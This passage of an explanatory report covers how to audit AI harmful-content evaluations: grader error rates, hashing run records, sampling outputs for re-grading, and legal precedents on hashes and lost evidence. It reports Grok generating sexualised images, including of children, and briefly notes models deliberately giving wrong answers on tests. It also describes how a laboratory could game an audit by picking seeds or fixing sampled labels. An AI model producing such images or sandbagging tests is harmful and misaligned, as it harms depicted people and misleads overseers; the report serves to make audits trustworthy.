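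A simple percentage is misleading when prohibited outputs are rare. Suppose two graders each flag 200 of the 10,000 outputs, and 120 of these are the same. They agree on 98.4% of the outputs, which sounds excellent. But two graders that each flagged 2% of the outputs at random would agree on 96.1%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.984 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961) ≈ 0.59

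A person can then read the outputs on which the graders disagree. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight graders rejected 918 of the 1,040 outputs, and all eight accepted 10. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 outputs that the human reader judged harmful, so reading about a tenth of the outputs would have settled most of the difficult cases.

Agreement does not show that graders are right, however. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its four graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, and averaging several graders' scores didn't solve the problem. The laboratory therefore also needs people to check outputs that the graders agree on.

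To calculate the automatic grader's error rates, the laboratory needs a lawful calibration set, which is a collection of outputs that both people and the grader have labelled. Specificity is fairly easy to measure, because nearly all of a run's outputs are harmless and people can safely read thousands of them. Sensitivity is harder to measure. In the example, only 11 of the 9,800 unflagged outputs were harmful, so a person who read 1,000 of them at random would expect to find about one. The laboratory will usually have to add known harmful outputs from the same model, which it can often do lawfully for weapons instructions or malware.

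For CSAM, a laboratory without legal authority can measure only the specificity. It can still publish the lowest true rate consistent with the flags by setting the sensitivity to 100% in the formula, which gives 1.0% in the example. In the United Kingdom, AISI and the Home Office are to consult experts on the conditions for authorised testing, including how to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. Those conditions could require testers to measure a grader's sensitivity before deleting anything and publish the figure.

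The people who label the set need to know the subject they are judging. Wan and colleagues point out that someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. The laboratory should record the labellers' expertise and the instructions they followed, and the labellers should not see the automatic grader's verdict before they give their own.

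The grader can answer a short, fixed list of questions about each output instead of assigning a single label. The questions cover whether the model refused, whether it did what the prompt asked, whether the result could plausibly cause harm, how many steps any procedure contained, and whether any real person appeared. If the laboratory later adopts a narrower definition of "prohibited", it can often recalculate the violation rate from these answers.

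The grader should answer each question with a number or a fixed choice, since a free-text summary of a weapons procedure may repeat the dangerous part. Similarly, an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues describes a withheld answer by the number of missing steps and their approximate length. Any mistakes the grader makes will remain in the description, so the calibration has to cover each question as well as the final label. The laboratory might also keep a small sample of the outputs for re-grading, where that is lawful.

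### What STREAM asks testers to report

STREAM, the reporting checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed public standard for much of this record. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how testers built and graded it, how they got the model to perform, the scores, what they compared the scores with, and how they interpreted them. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it, and nothing otherwise. Twenty-three experts from government, companies, universities and civil society commented on drafts.

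If a model did the grading, the report should name it and describe any changes made to it. For full credit, the report must also include an example of the grader's instructions, redacted if necessary, and say whether the final score combines several attempts at grading. If people did the grading, the report should say how many there were, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. It should also state how closely they agreed and how they settled disagreements.

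STREAM does not require enough information to correct a violation rate. Testers are asked to report whether they compared the automatic grader with people or with another automatic grader, and to give a measure of agreement such as kappa. That measure does not show how many of the grader's errors were misses and how many were false alarms. A tester who made no comparison can still get full credit by briefly explaining why. A laboratory should publish the full table of human labels against automatic ones, which contains nothing hazardous.

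This version of the standard also covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and McCaslin and colleagues caution that it is not sufficient for red teaming. The standard assesses how well a company reports a test, so a badly designed test can score highly if the report describes it fully. Its requirements on grading would still suit most harmful-content evaluations.

### Estimating Grok's sexualised images

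A case from January 2026 shows how grader error affects a widely quoted number. Outsiders could count the sexualised images Grok made for X users because it posted them publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

The Center, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images and used an AI tool to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, and that 101 of those probably showed children. The Center estimated the totals by multiplying each share by the total number of images. Because the sample had only 101 images of children, sampling error alone could put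 the estimate for children anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

Grader error matters far more for the smaller count. If none of the 20,000 images showed a sexualised child, a tool with the 1% false-alarm rate from the invented example would still wrongly flag about 200, roughly twice the 101 the Center found. The same tool would hardly affect the finding that most of the images were sexualised. The accuracy of the 23,000 figure therefore depends on whether people checked the 101 images and on how many the tool missed.

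The estimate also isn't a violation rate. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center did not look at the prompts, so it could not tell altered photographs of real people from invented scenes. The estimate also excludes requests that Grok refused, since they produced no images. The Center counted a realistic image as "sexualised" if it showed anyone in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing.

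*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes a *New York Times* analysis of 525,000 images, which gave different figures. One AI model found the images containing women, another judged whether they were sexual, and people checked a selection. The newspaper cautiously estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

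In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) had a Google model answer the same questions about each of 20,000 images: whether it showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether the person wore minimal clothing or was a public figure. The model judged that 53% of the images showed someone in minimal clothing and that 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked the clothing results by hand on 100 images. She separately looked through the 2% and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing.

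Thirty in 20,000 is less than a third of the Center's 101. The difference could come from the dates, since Bouchaud's images ran from 25 December to 1 January and the Center's began on 29 December. The definitions or the graders could also explain it. The published totals are not enough to tell which, but labels for each image, with dates and separate answers on age and clothing, would allow a much closer comparison.

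Both groups had to handle images that might be illegal to possess. Bouchaud documented the worst outputs but declined to publish them. Neither Conger and colleagues nor Engadget reports whether the Center stored, reported or deleted the 101 images it identified. By 15 January, only 29% of them were still accessible on X, so an outsider could no longer re-grade the full set from the public posts.

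## Fix the record with hashes, and know what a hash proves

A laboratory that has deleted its outputs could change the labels a year later, and nobody outside could tell. To rule this out, it can hash the record on the day of the test and publish the hash. This takes seconds and needs only free software.

### Hashing 10,000 outputs

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to make two files with the same hash. A laboratory therefore can't prepare a harmful output and a mild substitute with the same hash and decide later which to show. Finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The older function MD5 lacks this protection, because researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash.

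For the run of 10,000 prompts in the invented example, the procedure is as follows:

1. When the model returns an output, the program generates a salt, which is a fresh random value of 32 bytes. It joins the salt to the output and hashes the two together.
2. Once the grader has labelled the output, the program writes a row in the run record with the prompt's identifier, the salted hash, the label, the score and the time.
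3. The program hashes every row and combines the 10,000 row hashes into a single 32-byte value, the root.
4. The laboratory gets an outside service to timestamp the root, then publishes the root and the timestamp.

The combining step uses a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The program pairs neighbouring hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains. With only four rows, whose hashes are A, B, C and D, the root would be

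root = H( H(A, B), H(C, D) )

where H is the hash function. To prove that the second row was in the record, the laboratory would show the row itself, A, and H(C, D). Anyone could then compute B from the row and work up to the root.

For 10,000 rows, the program adds filler entries to bring the list to 16,384 (2¹⁴), so that the entries pair off evenly in every round. It reaches the root after fourteen rounds. Before hashing, the program puts one marker in front of rows and a different one in front of pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a row.

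Suppose an auditor asks to see row 4,217. The laboratory hands over the row and 14 "sibling" hashes, one for each level of the tree. The auditor hashes the row, joins the result to the first sibling, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining sibling. The row number determines whether each sibling goes on the left or the right. If the final value equals the published root, the row was in the record when the laboratory computed the root. If someone had since changed the label from "prohibited" to "not prohibited", the values would not match.

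The siblings take 14 × 32 = 448 bytes, compared with 320,000 bytes for the full list of row hashes. A run of a million outputs would need 20 siblings, or 640 bytes. A plain hash of the whole record would guard against editing equally well, but an auditor would need the whole record to check it. With a Merkle tree, the laboratory can prove that one row is in the record without revealing the other 9,999, some of which may refer to hazardous prompts.

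Proving that one row was in the record does not prove the total. To confirm that the laboratory flagged 200 of 10,000 outputs, the auditor needs all the rows and can rebuild the root from them. Giving the auditor all the rows is usually safe if they identify prompts by number.

If the output still exists, the laboratory can also give it and its salt to an auditor who may lawfully see them. The auditor hashes the two together and compares the result with the salted hash in the row. A match shows that this is the output the laboratory recorded on the day of the test, so the auditor can re-grade it.

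### What a timestamp adds

Without a reliable date, the laboratory could rewrite the record, compute a new root and present it as the original. A time-stamping authority prevents this by signing the root together with the current time, without seeing any of the record. European Union law presumes that the date on a "qualified" timestamp is accurate. An auditor who doubts one authority can ask for timestamps from two, or ask the laboratory to print the root in a newspaper.

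A timestamp shows only that the record existed by a certain time. The laboratory might have made it months earlier, perhaps with an older version of the model. The laboratory can partly address this by including in the record a number that nobody could have known before the day of the test, such as one from a public service that publishes random numbers at regular intervals. This shows when the laboratory assembled the record, but the outputs could still be older.

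A timestamp also does not stop a laboratory from running the test several times and publishing only the lowest violation rate. This would be harder to hide if the laboratory published a timestamped plan before sending any prompts. The plan would contain hashes of the prompt list, the grader's instructions and the model's weights, along with the number of attempts. The laboratory would number its runs and publish a root for each, including those it abandoned. An outsider could ask about a missing number, but would still not learn of a test that the laboratory never announced.

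### What remains when the output is gone

Once the laboratory has deleted an output, nobody can show what text produced its hash. An auditor can confirm that row 4,217 contained the label "prohibited" and a certain 32-byte value on the date of the timestamp. That value could have come from a complete set of weapons instructions, a refusal or a blank page. At most it shows that some file existed by that date, and even this requires some trust, because 32 random bytes look exactly like a hash.

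A dishonest laboratory could therefore invent all 10,000 rows and publish a valid root for them. The root would also be valid if the laboratory were honest but its grader were poor. At the error rates assumed earlier, about half of the 200 flags are false alarms, and all of those rows would pass the auditor's check.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats these two questions separately. It describes a system for customers who pay a cloud company to train or run a model. The company hashes intermediate results as it works and sends the hashes to the customer, who later picks parts of the computation to check. Matching hashes confirm that the stored results are the ones the company recorded. To check that those results are correct, the system has to compute those parts again in a sealed area of a processor. The equivalent for a harmful-content test is grading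 the output again, which requires having the output.

The hashes are therefore most useful before deletion. If the root is already public when an auditor chooses which outputs to re-grade, the laboratory cannot swap in milder ones. After deletion, an output's hash can only show whether a repeated run produced exactly the same file and whether a leaked file came from the test.

Both uses require the salt, so the laboratory has to decide whether to delete it along with the output. Anyone who has the row and the salt can test guesses about the output. This is a risk for an answer of one or two words, but it hardly matters for a long text or an image, which nobody could guess in full. The laboratory should delete the salts of short outputs and store any others separately from the run record.

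### Why the salt must be secret

Without a salt, a hash can reveal a short or predictable text. An attacker can hash likely texts until one matches, without having to reverse the hash, and an ordinary graphics card can try billions a second.

Unsalted hashes can reveal which prompts a model refused, because models often refuse in the same words. If 6,000 of the 10,000 outputs were the same sentence, their unsalted hashes would be identical. Someone who knew the model's usual refusal could hash it and see which prompts had matching outputs. The remaining prompts would be the ones most worth trying. With a different random salt for each output, identical refusals have unrelated hashes. The salted hash also makes the row unpredictable, so nobody can work out its label by hashing the row once with "prohibited" and once with "not prohibited".

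In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) tried to use hashes to publish an exam on dangerous subjects without revealing the answers. The answer key to an ordinary benchmark on biological weapons would itself be a guide to the subject. In a "hashmark", the questions are readable but the answers appear only as hashes. A developer puts the questions to a model, hashes its answers in the same way and counts the matches.

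The organiser of the exam never sees the answers. Experts write questions, hash their own answers, and send the questions and hashes to the organiser, who passes the questions to the other experts. Those experts hash their answers and leave blank any question they are unsure of. The organiser keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match.

Developers have to be able to hash their answers, so the salt in this design can't be secret, and Bricman uses the question itself. This prevents an attacker from preparing one table of hashed answers and using it on every question, but the attacker can still guess the answer to a particular question, in at most two guesses if it is yes or no. A laboratory's own record can avoid this weakness.

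Bricman's main protection against guessing is a deliberately slow hash function. With the settings suggested in the paper, one core of a consumer processor manages about one guess a minute. Trying 100,000 chemical names would then take 69 days, but an attacker who rented 1,000 such cores could finish in under two hours. A language model could shorten the search by ranking the most likely answers. Bricman acknowledges this problem and argues that the aim is to make the search less attractive than other ways of getting the information.

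Hashmarks also require an exact match. Changing one character of an answer completely changes its hash, so each question needs an answer with a single correct wording, such as a chemical's standard name. The answer must also be hard to guess. The method cannot grade a procedure written in free text, so it cannot replace a grader for measuring a violation rate. It also cannot detect when a model knows an answer and deliberately gives a wrong one.

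### Perceptual hashes find copies of known images

Companies that search users' files for illegal images need a different kind of hash. Resizing a picture or saving it again changes its cryptographic hash completely, so a trivial edit would hide a known image. A perceptual hash stays similar after such edits. EPIC, an American privacy group, points out that perceptual hashing is therefore designed to match files that are not identical.

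The best-known systems are Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ. PDQ shrinks an image to a small grey square and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark. It records a 1 for each pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for each weaker one. Software compares two images by counting the bits that differ, and Meta suggests treating the images as a match if 31 or fewer do. A higher limit finds more edited copies but also matches more unrelated images.

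These systems compare a file with a list of images that people have already identified as CSAM. A newly generated image isn't on any list, so the absence of a match doesn't show whether it is CSAM. A match with a test output would be a serious finding, because it would suggest that the model had reproduced a real abuse image from its training data. A laboratory still needs a grader to label the outputs that don't match.

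Perceptual hashes are also unsuitable for fixing a record. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) cites earlier attacks that altered images to fool PDQ and PhotoDNA, including some designed to match a chosen hash. A laboratory that could do this might later replace the recorded image with a harmless one.

A perceptual hash can also reveal part of the image. Microsoft at first described PhotoDNA hashes as irreversible, but a blog post later argued that they might hold enough information to reconstruct a picture. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes neural networks trained on 1,000 images to rebuild pictures from four kinds of hash. One measure of success was similarity to the original under aHash, a simple perceptual hash. In the best cases, this was 100% for pictures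 rebuilt from PhotoDNA hashes and 96.88% for those rebuilt from PDQ hashes.

Those figures are less alarming than they sound, because aHash in its usual form divides a picture into 64 cells and records only whether each is lighter or darker than average. Two pictures could score 100% and differ in every detail, and a score of 96.88% means that 62 of the 64 cells match. The figures are also the best results, not typical ones. Even so, a blurred outline of an intimate image can harm the person in it, and the researchers conclude that perceptual hashes are as sensitive as the images. A laboratory should not publish these hashes with its run record.

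### Searching LAION-5B

In the best-known use of perceptual hashes to audit an AI system, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the LAION-5B dataset for CSAM in 2023 without viewing any. LAION-5B is a public list of more than five billion links to images, with captions, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel selected links that an automatic classifier had rated very likely to be unsafe, then used PhotoDNA to compare the images with lists of known abuse material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully examine such images, checked many of the matches.

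The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and the matching could find only known images. LAION removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and released the cleaned version in August 2024.

This audit produced a useful result because the links still led to the images, and an organisation with the authority to view them checked the matches. If a laboratory deletes its outputs and publishes only their hashes, an auditor has neither the content nor confirmation from an authorised organisation that has viewed it.

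### Amazon's million reports

Amazon's search of its own training data shows what can happen when a company reports matches without that information. In the first half of 2025, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, received 485,000 reports connected with AI, 380,000 of them from Amazon. *The New York Times* published the figures under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, and politicians and other journalists repeated that interpretation for months.

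In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* revealed that the reports came from scans of material Amazon had collected to train its models. Amazon said none of the reports concerned AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, blames part of the confusion on NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single "Generative AI" checkbox that companies tick for anything from a generated image to a known image in training data.

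Most of the matches were also wrong. Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything, and by the end of 2025 it had sent 1,098,047 reports about training data. Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that human reviewers had since confirmed 4,376 cases. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon withdrew those reports.

Even an accurate scanner can produce such a result, for the same reason as the grader in the invented example. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If the total was two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged only about one item in 1,800.

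NCMEC could not have discovered this from the reports, which contained neither the files nor their hashes, according to an NCMEC staff member quoted by Pfefferkorn. NCMEC learned about the false positives only in the week before Bloomberg's story, although The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) quotes the head of the CyberTipline calling the volume "really an outlier".

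The police could not act on the reports either. According to NCMEC's account in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable because they gave no location or suspect. An Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company designed its systems not to collect or retain information about the content or the user. Amazon has since given NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed images and says that future reports will contain more detail.

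Amazon avoided holding illegal material by keeping less information, but this meant nobody else could tell a real match from a false one. A laboratory that reports matches should at least record which list it used, how close each match was and whether a person looked at the image, all of which it can do without keeping the image.

### Proving a copy in court

American courts accept hashes as proof that a copy is genuine. A party offering evidence must normally show that it is what the party claims, often by calling a witness. Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify in writing, rather than testify, that a "process of digital identification" has confirmed data copied from a device or file. This usually means that the hashes of the copy and the original match. The other side must get notice and a chance to object.

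The rule would help a laboratory show that the run record it produces in court is the one it made on the day of the test. It would not help with a deleted output, because no copy would remain to compare. Even when the record is genuine, the other side can argue that the grader was wrong or that the court should exclude the labels for some other reason.

A companion rule, 902(13), covers records that an electronic system generates. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* reprints its text, which requires the certificate to show that the system "produces an accurate result". That should be easy to show for a log of when each prompt was sent, but much harder for labels from an error-prone automatic grader.

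### What a match establishes when nobody has looked

Several American courts have ruled on how much a hash match reveals about an unopened file. In *United States v. Wilson* (Judge Berzon, 2021), Google's software matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to images that Google employees had earlier classified as child pornography. Google reported the attachments to NCMEC without opening them. A police investigator in San Diego then looked at them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's account and home.

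The police may repeat a search that a private company already made, but they need a warrant to go further. The government argued that the investigator learned nothing new, because Google already knew what the images were. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and overturned Wilson's federal conviction. As far as the court could tell, Google had kept only the hashes, so none of its employees could have shown anyone the original images. The report contained a two-character code for the child's approximate age and the type of act. Berzon wrote that the files were "at most 'suspected' child pornography" until the investigator opened them.

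Appeals courts have since disagreed. In *United States v. Richard Brillhart* (Judge Newsom, 2026), the Eleventh Circuit sided with the Fifth and Sixth and held that the police may open a matched file without a warrant. Newsom rejected Berzon's comparison of a hash to a label on a box because software computes the hash from the file's entire contents. He cited estimates that two different files have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of sharing a hash, with some estimates far lower.

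The Second and Fourth Circuits agree with the Ninth. In *United States v. Lowers* (Judge Thacker, 2026), the government relied on similar odds but admitted that it had offered no evidence about Google's software. The only evidence in the case undercut the government's argument, because a Google employee had stated that the system finds "exact or very similar" images. The odds that Newsom cited are for files that match exactly by accident, so they do not apply to software that also accepts similar images. Amazon's experience shows how often such software can be wrong. In April 2026, Michael Gasper asked the Supreme Court to review a Wisconsin ruling in another case, *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026).

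These decisions concern privacy and do not set a standard for auditing AI tests. But even Newsom's view gives little support to a laboratory that has kept only hashes. In *Brillhart*, the match was informative because a Google employee had looked at an identical file and classified it. A newly generated output has no earlier copy, so its hash can only be matched to the laboratory's own label.

*Wilson* also suggests how to make that label more useful. The court agreed that the police might have obtained a warrant without opening the files if they had explained more about how Google screened images. The equivalent explanation for a deleted output is the grader's instructions and measured error rates. The laboratory should hash these with the rows so that they get the same timestamp.

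## Choose a sample to keep, and delete the rest

To check the labels, an auditor has to re-grade some outputs, but seldom all 10,000. The auditor can estimate roughly how many labels are wrong from a random sample, and the laboratory can then delete most of the rest. Chemists and police forces made similar choices long before AI, because much of what they test is perishable, bulky or dangerous.

### What other laboratories keep

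Under US rules, laboratories that test chemicals for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must keep their raw data, protocols and final reports, in most cases for at least five or ten years (40 CFR 792.190 and 792.195). They may discard specimens of blood, urine, soil, water and plants after quality assurance verification. The EPA can release a laboratory in writing from having to keep other specimens, and normally does so on request after a government audit finds that the laboratory followed the rules.

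An AI laboratory could copy this timing by keeping every output until an auditor releases it in writing. The EPA rules give weaker support for deleting outputs at all, because text files don't decay in storage as blood does. An output is also arguably closer to raw data than to a specimen, since nobody can check an output's label without the output itself.

AI testers should not handle records of negative results the way the nuclear industry's drug-testing program does. *Recordkeeping requirements for collection sites, licensee testing facilities, and laboratories*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, requires laboratories to keep all test data for at least two years but lets them destroy the custody forms for negative specimens once they have recorded a summary. In a harmful-content evaluation, the negatives are the 9,800 unflagged outputs, which include any violations the grader missed.

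Seized drugs are a closer match to hazardous outputs, because storing them is itself a risk. A federal rule, 28 CFR 50.21, requires law enforcement agencies to destroy large seizures and keep only a set amount. A New Mexico court applied it in January 2024 in *United States v. Chavez*. The Drug Enforcement Administration had tested, weighed and photographed 1,273 grams of suspected fentanyl and about 450 grams of suspected methamphetamine. It planned to keep 800 grams of the suspected fentanyl and 100 grams of the suspected methamphetamine, twice the amounts named in the charges, and destroy the rest.

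Christopher Chavez, the defendant, asked the court to save everything in case he later wanted fingerprint tests. The court refused, holding that destruction is the default and that the rule lets only prosecutors ask for an exception. An auditor should not accept those terms from a laboratory, because the laboratory alone would decide how much of the evidence it produced to keep.

The US customs agency divides the drugs it seizes in a similar way. According to the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG, 2021), a Drug Enforcement Administration laboratory analyses the drugs and separates a sample from the bulk. The customs agency stores the sample in a permanent vault as evidence and should destroy the rest.

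A retained sample of model outputs is less informative than a retained sample of drugs. A few grams from a well-mixed bag have the same composition as the rest, so a chemist can test them and learn what the agency burned. Model outputs differ from one another, so re-grading one doesn't show whether the grader was right about another. An auditor can use a sample of outputs only to estimate how many labels are wrong, and only if the sample was chosen at random.

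### When lost evidence makes a trial unfair

American courts have ruled on how much it matters when nobody can repeat a test. Those rulings limit governments in criminal cases and do not bind a company testing its own model, but the reasoning is useful.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Trombetta* (1984). California police measured the alcohol in drivers' breath with a machine and did not save the breath samples. Four drivers argued that this was unfair because they could not have the samples re-tested. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the state must preserve evidence only if its value to the defence was apparent before it was lost and the defendant cannot reasonably get comparable evidence elsewhere.

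The drivers had other ways to challenge the result. The machine took two readings, which had to agree within 0.02. Before and after each test, officers filled it with clean air and checked that it read zero. The state calibrated it weekly and let defendants see the calibration results and some of the calibration samples. A harmful-content evaluation can have close equivalents: two independent graders, some outputs known to be harmless, and a calibration set that the laboratory keeps.

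But the Supreme Court said in a footnote that the importance of the breath samples depends on how reliable the machine is. It thought a saved sample would almost always confirm the Intoxilyzer's reading. Automatic graders are much less reliable. At the error rates assumed in the invented example, re-grading would overturn about half of the 200 flags. *Trombetta* is therefore a poor argument for deleting everything as soon as the grader has finished.

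Four years later the Court made it even harder for defendants to challenge the loss of evidence. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate clothing that might have cleared Youngblood of assaulting a child. The Court held that losing "potentially useful" evidence violates the Constitution only if the police acted in bad faith. It applied the same test in *Illinois v. Fisher* (2004), where Chicago police had destroyed a bag of cocaine under their normal procedure. The defendant had asked for the evidence more than ten years earlier, before he fled, and a state court had called it his only hope of exoneration, but the Supreme Court still required him to show bad faith.

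Whether someone deleted records in bad faith would be a poor test for AI audits. *Reimagining Youngblood's Bad Faith Requirement*, a law review article, points out that direct evidence of an official's intent is unlikely to exist, and that prosecutors are unlikely to volunteer it if it does. Several states have rejected the bad-faith test under their own constitutions, and Justice Stevens cited decisions from nine of them in *Fisher*.

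Youngblood's case shows how risky it is to guess what lost evidence would have proved. The trial judge told the jurors that if the state had lost evidence, they could infer that the truth was against the state's interest. They convicted him anyway, and Stevens took this as a sign that the evidence had not mattered. In 2000, DNA tests on what was left of the evidence showed that Youngblood was innocent. A laboratory that is confident its outputs have no further use could be equally wrong, which is a reason to keep a sample even after an auditor has approved the labels.

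The judge's instruction suggests a better rule than one that depends on bad faith. If the auditor asks for an output and the laboratory cannot provide it, the auditor should count it as prohibited, whatever the reason. A developer that wants a low violation rate then gains nothing by losing files. If the tester would benefit from a high rate, as a rival company might, the auditor should count missing outputs as harmless instead. The rule also distorts the violation rate little when the law required the deletion. If the laboratory had to destroy a flagged output that appeared to be CSAM, the auditor still counts it as a violation, and the report can state how many such cases there were.

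### Commit, draw, re-grade, delete

The order of work matters as much as the size of the sample:

1. Before the run, the laboratory publishes the planned sample size and what it will do if the auditor finds errors.
2. After the run, it publishes the root, which fixes every output and label.
3. The auditor or a public random source draws the rows to check.
4. People re-grade those outputs without seeing the original labels.
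5. The auditor releases the remaining outputs in writing, and the laboratory deletes them unless it has a legal duty to keep them.

In some election audits, counties submit their results before anyone knows which ballots officials will check. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 434-261-116*, counties that take part in one kind of audit must submit their list of ballots and their unofficial results by 5 p.m. on the sixth day after the election. On the seventh day, the secretary of state holds a public meeting to choose a random seed, the number software uses to generate the sample.

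Colorado makes the seed by rolling 20 ten-sided dice in public, one for each digit, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2023) also require the state to publish a risk limit, which sets how strict the audit will be, at least 32 days before the election. The risk limit is the largest chance the state will accept that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome. For statewide contests, it may not exceed 5% in the usual type of audit.

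An AI auditor could also roll dice to produce a seed. A public program would hash the seed together with 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, and turn each hash into a row number between 1 and 10,000, skipping repeats. Anyone with the seed could run the program and get the same rows.

If the auditor instead drew the rows before the laboratory published the root, the laboratory could correct the labels on those rows, or replace the outputs, and leave the errors everywhere else. The sample would then show no errors, and the auditor would overestimate the accuracy of the full record. The laboratory could do the same if it learned the auditor's verdicts before committing to its own labels.

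A laboratory that draws its own sample can cheat even with a genuine random number generator. If 5% of its labels are wrong and it knows which ones, about one in 21 random samples of 59 labels will contain no errors. The laboratory can try seeds until it finds such a sample, which takes a laptop less than a second, and publish that seed as if it were the first it tried. Using the root as the seed has the same weakness, because the laboratory can change one salt, get a new root and try again. The seed therefore has to come from a source the laboratory does not control, and it has to be generated after the root is timestamped.

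Deleting the unsampled outputs before the re-grading is finished prevents the auditor from drawing more if the first sample contains unexpected errors. Deleting outputs before the sample is drawn is worse, because the auditor can then sample only what the laboratory chose to keep.

The re-graders should know as little as possible about the responses they are reading. In the human check for *SARSteer*, the annotators could not see which model had produced a response, whether the defence being tested was on, or the automatic grader's verdict. A laboratory's own staff can re-grade this way, but an outsider's verdicts will be more convincing.

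This procedure requires the laboratory to store all 10,000 outputs for days or weeks instead of discarding each one from memory. The laboratory can avoid most of that storage by letting the auditor draw the sample during the run. After grading each output, the laboratory sends the auditor the hash of the row and says whether the grader flagged it. The auditor's computer replies "keep" or "delete" at random, perhaps keeping one in four flagged outputs and three in 100 of the others. The laboratory would end up with about 50 flagged and 294 unflagged outputs, and would have committed to each label before learning whether anyone would check it. However, the auditor could not draw more outputs later.

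### How many outputs to re-grade

If a share e of the labels is wrong, the chance that n randomly drawn outputs include no wrong label is (1 − e)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor needs enough outputs to bring that figure down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

At a 5% error rate this gives 59 outputs, and at 1% it gives 299. Dividing three by the error rate gives approximately the same results, 60 and 300.

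The auditor can manage with fewer when the group is small, because each output drawn leaves fewer places for the errors to be. If 10 of the 200 flagged outputs are mislabelled, the chance of missing all of them in a sample of n is

C(190, n) / C(200, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This first falls below 5% at n = 51.

| Group | Wrong labels | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
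|---|---|---|
| Any large run | 5% | 59 |
| Any large run | 1% | 299 |
| 200 flagged outputs | 10 | 51 |
| 9,800 unflagged outputs | 11 | About 2,340 |

Finding one error shows only that errors exist. If about 99 of the 200 flags are false alarms, as in the invented example, checking five outputs gives a 97% chance of finding one. The auditor needs a larger sample to estimate how many there are. With 51 outputs, the margin of error would typically be about 12 percentage points, so the auditor could report that between about 75 and 123 of the flags were false.

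If all 51 labels are right, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 10 of the 200 flags are wrong. The auditor also has to sample the other 9,800 outputs, because checking only flagged outputs can't find violations that the grader missed.

Missed violations are much harder to find. The invented example has only 11, so a random sample of 299 unflagged outputs has a 29% chance of including at least one. Even if the sample contained none, there could still be up to 97 missed violations, enough to raise the violation rate from 2% to nearly 3%. The laboratory should publish that upper limit along with the result, because "The auditor found no missed violations" would be misleading on its own.

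The auditor can use the grader's scores to find missed violations more efficiently. Suppose 800 of the unflagged outputs scored close to the cutoff and 9,000 scored well below it. The auditor re-grades 400 from each group and finds five missed violations, all in the borderline group. Treating all the re-graded outputs as one random sample would suggest that the grader missed about 61 violations in the whole run. The correct method is to estimate each group separately and add the results. Five in 400 implies 10 among the 800 borderline outputs, and the estimate for the other group is zero, so the total is 10.

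*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) recommends this kind of weighting by group size. It also warns that checking mostly low-confidence outputs can under-represent errors among confident ones. Those errors are the main uncertainty here, because even if a sample of 400 out of 9,000 outputs contains no violations, up to 65 could have been missed. A sample chosen for difficulty has a similar problem, so *Beyond Attack Success Rate* does not estimate an attack success rate from its 240 re-read outputs.

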